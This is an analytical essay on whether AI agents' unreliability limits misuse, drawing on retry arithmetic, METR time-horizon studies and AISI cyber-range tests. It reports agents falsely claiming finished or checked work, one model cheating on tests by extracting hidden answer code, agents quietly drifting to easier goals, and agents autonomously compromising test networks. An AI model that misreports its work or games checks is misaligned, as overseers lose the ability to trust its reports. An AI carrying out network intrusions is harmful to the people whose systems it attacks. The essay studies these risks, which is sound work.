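*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect in programming. The researchers let models retry until their code passed a limited set of tests, then ran a more thorough set. Weaker models more often produced wrong code that passed the first set, and some could not have matched a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers assigned a penalty to accepting wrong code, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero for weak models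 when the penalty was high.

Agents' own checks are not good enough to close this gap. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined ten agents that work through a command line in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* The agents checked their finished solutions more than 99% of the time, but on average they caught only 61% of the wrong ones and repaired 49% of the errors they caught. When a check found no error, the solution was right about half the time. Multiplying the 61% and 49% averages suggests that the agents caught and repaired roughly 30% of their wrong solutions. This is a rough value for r, the share of errors repaired, though it applies to whole solutions and not to single steps.

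Agents can also report work as complete when they haven't finished or checked it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve agents to review sets of files. In 68% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the omission. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that tried to return a purchase on a shopping site. The testers had forged the site's confirmation, and the agent reported success without checking the order's status. A defender could exploit this habit by setting up decoys.

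Outside checks seem to make agents much less likely to claim success falsely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by customer-service agents. In airline and retail tasks, the agent had falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of the failures. In telephone support, where the simulated customer could see whether the device worked, the figure was 3%. Other differences between the domains may explain part of this gap. A second AI model worked badly as the checker, as no judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

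False reports of success would hamper an attacker less when it is easy to check whether a step worked. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call success in attacking software "self-certifying", because a working break-in is its own proof, whereas a repair that stops one attack may leave others open. Wei and colleagues also consider clear checks of success unusually common in computer security. This point holds best for single technical steps. An intruder may know at once that he has got in but have no good way to tell whether anyone noticed. In a laboratory, a false success may go unnoticed for weeks, and all the work built on it is wasted.

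### When a failure ends the campaign

So far a failure has cost the attacker only the price of the attempt. It may also alert a defender, lead to an arrest or use up the only opportunity. Suppose each failed attempt ends the whole campaign with probability q, and the attacker otherwise tries again for as long as necessary. Every attempt then has three possible outcomes: it succeeds, with probability p; it fails and ends the campaign, with probability (1 − p)q; or it fails and leaves the attacker free to continue. Since the last outcome only postpones the matter, the chance of eventual success is the share of the other two that success takes up:

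p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The false-pass calculation has the same form, because an attacker who mistakes a failed attempt for a success also stops trying. The table shows the chance of eventual success for three levels of reliability.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (q) | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 98% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 81% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 46% |

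If q is zero, the attacker eventually succeeds, however small p is. If q is 1, the attacker gets a single attempt, and the chance of success is p. Between these extremes, the chance of success depends roughly on how p compares with q. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is dangerous to a defender who stops the attacker after 1% of failed attempts, but only a modest threat to one who does so after half of them. If q is 10%, the same agent would make about nine attempts on average before succeeding or being stopped. Greater reliability helps the attacker most when failures are risky. For example, when q is 10%, increasing p from 1% to 10% raises the chance of eventual success from 9% to 53%.

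Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish settings that an attacker can reset from settings where failures leave traces. A person with a private copy of a program can fail repeatedly without anyone knowing. On a live network, defenders can respond to the traces of past failures, so the paper's model allows an attacker only one attempt there. The value of q describes settings between these extremes.

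*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models the same risk for states. It defines the "Stealth" of an attack tool as the probability that the tool will still be usable after it is used. This is close to 1 − q, except that it also counts losses after a successful attack. Stealth is lower against a vigilant target. The paper defines "Persistence" as the probability that the tool will remain usable if its owner doesn't use it. Persistence is usually below 1, so a long series of attempts carries a risk even if nobody notices the failures, because defenders may happen to fix the weakness in the meantime.

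Other groups can keep trying after one group's campaign ends. If 100 groups each have a 2% chance of eventual success, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. For the most serious attacks, though, the number of capable groups may be very small. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, applied the retry formula to such a case. In his illustrative example, two groups together make about six serious attempts in a decade, each with a 5.6% chance of ending in an attack, which gives a 29% risk over the decade. Cutting the chance per attempt to a quarter of that reduces the risk to 8%, almost in proportion. The same cut has a smaller proportional effect on the attacker with ten attempts at 30%, whose overall chance falls from 97% to 54%. Unreliability therefore reduces risk by the largest proportion when attempts are few and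 each is already unlikely to work. An agent could weaken that protection by improving the odds of each attempt or by enabling more groups to make one.

### Starting over or picking up where things went wrong

An attacker who can save his progress needs to repeat only the step that failed. Suppose a project has n steps and an agent gets each right with probability s. If it can retry a step from a saved state, it needs n/s step-attempts on average. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs

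(1 − s^n) / ((1 − s)s^n)

A task of ten steps, each with a 70% chance of success, takes about 14 step-attempts with saved progress and 115 without. For 20 steps, the figures are 29 and about 4,200.

If retries are limited, failures still compound to some extent. With up to three tries at each step, the agent has a 76% chance of completing ten steps but only a 6% chance of completing 100. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a position paper on the environments in which agents work, warns for this reason that retries do not remove the limit on long chains of steps. This is true for any fixed number of retries, but the number needed grows slowly as the chain gets longer. Seven tries at each step would give a 98% chance of completing all 100. Where steps are easy to repeat and check, an agent's unreliability offers little protection, even on a long project.

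Retrying, like recovery, requires the agent to notice the failure and be able to undo it. Li and colleagues had to reset their simulated company's records before each attempt, because many failed runs appeared to end normally after the agent had already changed something. Without the reset, the next attempt would have started from corrupted records. Software developers can restore yesterday's files, but an agent that works on live systems or physical materials often has no way to reset them.

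Human help at a few steps can change the result even more. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 18 steps right but only a 20% chance on each of the other two. Working alone, the agent completes the project in 3% of attempts. If a person takes over the two hard steps and has a 90% chance of getting each right, the completion rate rises to 68%, with the agent still doing nine tenths of the steps. The average number of attempts per success falls from about 30 to 1.5. If each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, the chance of eventual success rises from 26% to 95%.

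The person can also provide the success check that the agent lacks. But his time then becomes part of c, so he can no longer run hundreds of attempts in parallel, and he must be competent at the steps that are hard for the agent. A novice may be unable to do those steps or to recognise them, so he gains much less from dividing the work this way.

### Harm from failed attempts

All these calculations leave out the harm that a failed attempt can do to people other than the attacker. A failed attempt to steal a hospital's records could still leave its computers unusable, and an accident in a failed laboratory project could infect people nearby. An agent that misreports its work adds to the danger because its user may not know what it has damaged.

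The harm from failed attempts grows with the number of retries. An agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts fails 99 times, on average, for every success. If each failure does one hundredth as much damage as a success, the 99 failures together do about as much damage as the success. Unreliability can therefore make a planned catastrophe less likely while making smaller, unplanned harm more common.

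### What makes a project tolerant of failure

A single project may allow thousands of private attempts at its planning and software work, but only two or three at a later stage in the physical world. Retries then make the early stages almost certain to succeed, so the project's overall chance of success is close to that of the stage that allows the fewest attempts. The conditions below apply to each stage separately.

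| Condition | Many failures are affordable | Few failures are affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | There are many, and any one will do | Only one will do, or several must fall together |
| Cost of an attempt | Mostly computing time | Scarce materials, large sums or skilled labour |
| Feedback | Fast and hard to misread | Slow, ambiguous or easy to fake |
| Visibility | Failures stay private or look like ordinary activity | Failures expose the attacker or prompt a repair |
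| After a failure | Work resumes from the last good step | Work starts again from the beginning, or cannot restart |
| Cause of failure | Varies from one attempt to the next | Stays the same, such as a missing skill |

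## Experiments on how long and how consistently agents work

The formulas for compounding errors and for retries both use an agent's chance of success, which can only be found by testing. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an agent completes half the time. Other experiments test whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again, and whether it can keep track of a single job over a very long run.

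### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first collects tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which it used for its early 2026 figures, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, and a program marks the result as a pass or a fail. METR wants each task to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem. It therefore regards a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task.

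The second step is to time people. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, the square root of 2 × 8. These people are new to each task, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be faster.

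The agent then attempts each task, usually in six independent runs, with limits on its time and on the number of tokens (units of text) it may read and write. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and the reviewers correct the scores.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the passes and fails. METR (2026) sets out the formula in an analysis of its own modelling choices. With t as the length of a task, it amounts to

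S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

This is the log-logistic curve that Ord compared with his half-life model. H is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals H. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

H × (1/4)^(1/β)

To find out how uncertain the result is, METR repeats the calculation many times on random selections of its tasks and runs.

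### Horizons from 2025 to late 2026

The table gives 50% horizons for some leading models on the 1.1 suite.

| Model | METR first listed it | 50% horizon | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
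| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had slightly inflated recent models' horizons, so the figures for the first four models may be too high.

Time horizons grew faster than some specialists expected. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test suite had few very long tasks and agents could already complete nearly all of its tasks.

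The measured speed of growth depends partly on which tasks METR includes. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to a new suite of 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The change also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. For models released since 2024, the new suite gave a doubling time of 89 days.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from newer and longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The yearly factor would be between five and six at the slow end of the interval and about 50 at the fast end. The newest models are far ahead of those in the table. GPT-6 Astra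 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Even at the slow end of that interval, agents' present failures may not offer protection for long. If a harmful project fails because it is five times too long for today's agents, its length would stop being an obstacle in about a year, provided that the project resembles METR's tasks.

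### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

For Opus 4.6, METR's standard fit gave a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour and 10 minutes. The ratio between them was about ten, compared with about four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the roughly one year between the two models, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold, so at face value reliability was improving more slowly than ability.

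The curve for Opus 4.6 is very shallow, with β at about 0.6. On that curve, the agent completes 91% of 15-minute tasks, 66% of 4-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time is much shorter than the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

Part of this shallowness comes from the method. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail tasks that should be easy. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, because a single slope has to fit both easy and hard tasks. METR demonstrated this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

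METR then tried other curves. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit had the same slope for every model. With that curve, the horizons for Opus 4.6 were a little over 8 hours and about 1.6 hours. When METR also corrected for errors in the human timings, the ratio between the two horizons was between four and six under each method that produced both figures. This is close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the same corrections would change that model's figures too. The widening gap is therefore weak evidence that reliability has lagged.

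The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters more for some projects than for others. An attacker who can easily start again can plan around the 50% horizon, or a longer one at a lower success rate. Someone with a single chance needs to use the 80% horizon, or one at a higher success rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others.

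### Do the hours mean what they seem to mean?

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, but few people have completed the long tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the 1.1 suite that take at least eight hours, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have no valid human timing.

The existing timings are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths probably include some whose lengths METR has overestimated, which makes the best agents look better than they are. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

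Another bias works in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the successful human attempts and ignores people who never finished a task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that counting those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the rate of growth. The trend would be wrong if the error varied with task length, for instance because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that and asked METR for the data.

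A few tasks can also change a model's horizon substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose instructions and solutions are public, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the drop came from a few research engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done extremely well. Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 may just be very good at research engineering, in which case its horizon depends on how many of those tasks the suite contains.

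Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so equal steps on the chart are not equally hard. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and for the strongest models their curves nearly match those of the simpler method. But they warn that among longer tasks there could be new ranges where difficulty stays flat or rises unusually steeply. None of the tasks in the 1.1 suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so its results are a poor guide to projects that last for months.

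The scale may work even less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR in which the time humans needed for a task was only weakly related to agents' success at understanding videos. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relation across a broad range of paid work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, concludes that the resulting horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and tasks. A one-week horizon in software therefore doesn't establish what an agent could do in a week of laboratory work. Even within computing, researchers measure horizons for cyberattacks separately.

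### When an agent cheats

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if its cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains. METR regards none of the estimates as reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

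In its evaluation of the model, METR (2026) defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one case the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR believes the prompts in a scaffold can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ with other scaffolds. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary.

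For most users, cheating is a harder form of unreliability to deal with than ordinary failure. Suppose an agent completes half its tasks, cheats on another fifth and openly fails the rest. A user who can't detect the cheating sees a success rate of 70%, but two in seven of those successes are false.

The effect on misuse depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who asks for a laboratory plan and gets a document that only looks complete gains nothing and may lose months. Someone trying to break into a computer system has less reason to care how the agent gets in, since a forbidden shortcut may work as well as the intended route. Finding and exploiting bugs in a test environment also takes some of the same skills as attacking real software. Counting every cheat as a failure is therefore a fair way to measure how well an agent follows instructions, but it could understate what the agent might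 do for a hacker.

### Work with slow or unclear feedback

METR's older tasks have a clear finish that a program can check. The November 2026 update included tasks without one, and agents looked much weaker on them. Kinniment and colleagues report that agents did worse on costlier tasks and showed weaker judgement where feedback was slow or unclear.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that the models fell short on them.

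A likely reason is the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which line of research to pursue, because the results may take months to appear and people may disagree about whether the choice was good. If this explanation is right, horizons on checkable tasks could keep doubling while judgement improves more slowly.

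METR's earlier work on software had shown the same pattern. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, the estimated horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work.

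Evading detection and laboratory work both give slow or unclear feedback, and expensive steps are hard to repeat, so agents seem to be weakest at the stages of a harmful project where retries help least. This supports the sceptical claim better than any single time horizon does, although an attacker who copies a known method may need little of the originality that METR's design task required.

### Success once and success every time

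An 80% time horizon is an average over tasks, so it doesn't measure how consistently an agent performs on each one. For example, one agent might solve eight of ten tasks every time and never solve the remaining two, while another solves each of the ten in 80% of its runs. Both score 80%, so a time horizon could not distinguish them, though only the first is perfectly consistent.

METR's repeated runs show that real agents are closer to the first kind. Nguyen and Fithian measured how often an agent's runs on the same task either all passed or all failed. If the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the task's length, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been unanimous, but 83% were. Someone who has already tried such an agent on a task can predict how it will do on that task again, but a user with a new task still has to guess whether the agent will succeed.

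Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability more directly and found it improving much more slowly than ability. They looked at whether an agent behaves the same way in repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes in its conditions, and how predictable and severe its failures are. Their result is compatible with METR's expectation that every horizon will grow at a similar speed, because an agent could solve longer tasks at every average success rate and still be nearly as erratic as its predecessor when someone rewords a request.

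Even the strongest models are less consistent on easy questions than their scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

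Requiring consistency lowered the score from about 97% to 86% because the failures were spread over a range of questions, many of which the model could also answer correctly. If the model had failed the same few questions every time, its score would hardly have dropped. Independent errors at a rate of 3% would produce the same drop over five answers, since 0.97^5 is about 0.86. Some of the failures may have come from the changes in wording rather than from chance.

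Such errors would compound over a long project. An agent that made an uncorrected, project-ending error on 3% of its steps would finish 100 steps only about 5% of the time. The 3% rate is probably too high for routine steps, since the exam used questions that models had gotten wrong before. Retries or voting can remove scattered errors like these, unlike the repeated failures in METR's data, but only if the attacker catches them before they take effect.

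Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are more exposed to this weakness than agents that work through typed commands.

### Keeping a long job together

An agent that answers short questions consistently may still lose coherence over a long task, so measuring long-horizon coherence requires a test with one continuous job. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has an agent run a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is simple, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens, and the agent has to remember what it ordered and keep its plans up to date throughout.

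Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some agents misread a delivery schedule or forgot their orders. Others got sidetracked and rarely returned to the task. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these breakdowns and when the agent's context window (the text a model can take in at once) filled up, so a larger window would not necessarily have prevented them.

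Those models date from the beginning of 2025 or earlier, when METR's longest horizons were around an hour, so we can't use their rate of breakdown to predict that of current agents. The variation between runs is more informative, because it affects some users more than others. An attacker working on private copies of a program could discard the bad runs, but a shop owner has to deal with their consequences.

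Newer agents can stray from their task in ways that are harder to notice. In the 2026 research experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents completed all the engineering but abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day. A supervisor will soon notice that an agent is stuck in a loop, but may not notice that it has started to work competently on an easier problem than the one assigned, especially if he lacks the knowledge to tell the two problems apart.

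## Experiments with agents attacking test networks

A cyber range is a good test for this kind of drift, because an agent that settles for an easier goal never reaches the end of the attack. Attacking a range also requires more than solving a security puzzle, which usually requires finding and using a single weakness. An attack on a range takes dozens of steps, most of which depend on access or information gained earlier. The agent has to fix its errors along the way and remember what it has learned.

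The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run both kinds of test on leading models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles in April 2026. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

### Thirty-two steps in one run

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, ending in control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten runs, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

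If every step had been as hard as an expert puzzle and a single failure had ended the run, an agent with a 73% success rate on such puzzles would have finished about one run in 24,000. Most steps must therefore have been easier, or the agent must have recovered from many of its errors. If all the steps are equally hard, an agent that finishes 30% of runs gets through each step 96.3% of the time, including the times it recovers from an error.

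AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes later tests of a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, which corresponds to a 98.4% success rate per step. Cutting the rate of unrepaired errors by a little more than half was therefore enough to double the completion rate. Ten runs are a small sample, and two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on "Cooling Tower", which is built around industrial equipment and which no model had completed before. The earlier version had got stuck in the part of that range made up of ordinary office computers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

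Weaker models tend to stall partway. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the freely downloadable GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stopped making progress. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model, did not get as far. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long operation, and that the record of completed steps doesn't show which.

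Only the latter is unreliability in the sceptics' sense, and a better scaffold or a person who splits up the work may fix it. GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by about four months on single puzzles and by almost seven on the range The Last Ones. Sceptics would expect a wider gap on longer work, but AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

### Time horizons for hacking tasks

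AISI's cyber time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. AISI calculates it from self-contained exercises rather than from the ranges. It timed human experts on just over a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it derives from METR's software tasks. Over a year, horizons grow nearly threefold at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5 months if any single model is left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of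 a faster trend.

The exercises had become too easy to settle the question. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Yet both models failed many of their runs on the 20-hour range, where they could use up to 40 times as much text. The range's greater length may explain part of the difference, but a range also requires an agent to carry information from one machine to the next. A horizon measured on self-contained exercises may therefore overstate the length of attack an agent can complete.

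### Buying success with more effort

A token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, a rough measure of effort and cost. AISI limited the exercises behind its doubling estimates to 2.5 million tokens each so that it could compare old and new models. Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely helped much. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, attributes older models' early plateau to losing track of the situation, failing to recover from errors and planning badly, the same weaknesses that the sceptical claim relies on.

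Models released since November 2025 can use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The scaffold helped by compressing the record of earlier work so the model could keep track of more of it. Even at the 50-million limit, the average run cost only about $10.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. It also estimates that the trend in time horizons for models of the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Low token limits reduce success most on long tasks, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a human needs. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer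 than 30 million tokens. Some failures that look like unreliability therefore happen because the agent reached its token limit before it could finish.

Larger token budgets are an inefficient way to make agents reliable on hard tasks, though, because each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used its whole budget, one success would take 40 million tokens on average with the small budget and 167 million with the large one. An attacker who can fail without consequences would therefore do better with many short attempts, provided that failures are independent and the task fits into a short attempt. An attacker with only one chance would choose the larger budget, which makes success six times as likely.

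Beyond some point, extra tokens only prolong runs that the agent has already ruined. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult tasks first fell and then rose as the token budget grew.

A larger budget also helps most where an agent can check its own work. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Since an intruder can rarely check whether a defender has noticed the intrusion, a larger budget may improve an agent's technical success more than its stealth. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

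### A network with no planted way in

The spring 2026 ranges were easy in several respects. The networks were small, and AISI had planted weaknesses in them for the agent to find. The agent started with access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a failed step could not end the campaign.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It represents the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that it did not deliberately build in a route for the agents to find.

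OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and a technical fault unrelated to the model cut off the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

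An agent that succeeds twelve times in a row could still fail sometimes. But if its true success rate were 78%, the chance of twelve straight successes would be only about 5%, and it would be smaller still at lower rates. With a success rate of 78% or more, an attacker has little need to rely on retries.

The length of the runs, as well as their outcome, is evidence that the agents were reliable. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, while GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The agents received only a goal. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do on its ranges before. An agent that often lost its place or failed to repair its errors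 could not have done this for almost two days. For networks like this one, the Astra results contradict the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s judgement that AI systems cannot reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure fits the pattern from earlier tests, in which an agent tends to succeed or fail consistently on the same task. Retries probably would not have helped much, though AISI thinks more time, more tokens or different instructions might have. A model released a few months later succeeded every time. If agents can go from always failing to always succeeding that quickly, a defender who relies on their failures may get little warning.

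Several conditions favoured the agents. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The range had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had turned off one standard set of protections for technical reasons. The software lacked the latest security updates. A set-up mistake also let the agents reach internal systems they should have had to break into, although they still had no passwords. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI regards this as equivalent to starting with a foothold in the network, and it will test both starting points separately in the next version.

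Other conditions made the task harder for the models. They had no internet access or human help, and a small network with no real users has fewer ways in as well as less to search. AISI therefore describes the results as a minimum for what these models can do. Constantin adds that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in the company's safety framework.

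### Why other test networks look harder

Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University were much more sceptical. *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, their June 2026 paper, concluded that agents could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. They built eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, most of them decoys with no role in the intended attack, and prepared 15 real web applications with 110 known weaknesses. They tested six combinations of model and scaffold, three times each.

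The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, completed 31.7% of the network tasks per attempt and 43.9% at least once in three attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 31.7% chance of success, it would have completed 68% at least once, so retries helped much less than they would have under that assumption. On the web applications, it found 16.1% of the weaknesses per attempt and 28.2% at least once. Results also varied a lot between runs. On one machine, GPT-5.5 failed with a standard tool in one run and succeeded in another after writing its own tool.

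Liu and colleagues found two recurring faults in the failed network tasks. Agents spent many steps on machines that held nothing useful, where an experienced human tester would have picked out the ones worth investigating. After breaking into one system, they also failed to search it thoroughly for the information that would have let them into the next. A scaffold made for security testing did not solve the cases that the others had failed.

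These results are compatible with AISI's. The table compares the conditions of the three tests.

| Test | Starting point | Defences | Time or tokens | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Access to the network, with planted weaknesses | None | Up to 100 million tokens per run | 6 of 10 runs finished (Mythos Preview) |
| AgentCyberRange networks | An exposed machine that the agent has to break into | Decoys everywhere; protective software or a simulated defender in some | Up to 2 hours and 500 actions | 31.7% of tasks per attempt (GPT-5.5) |
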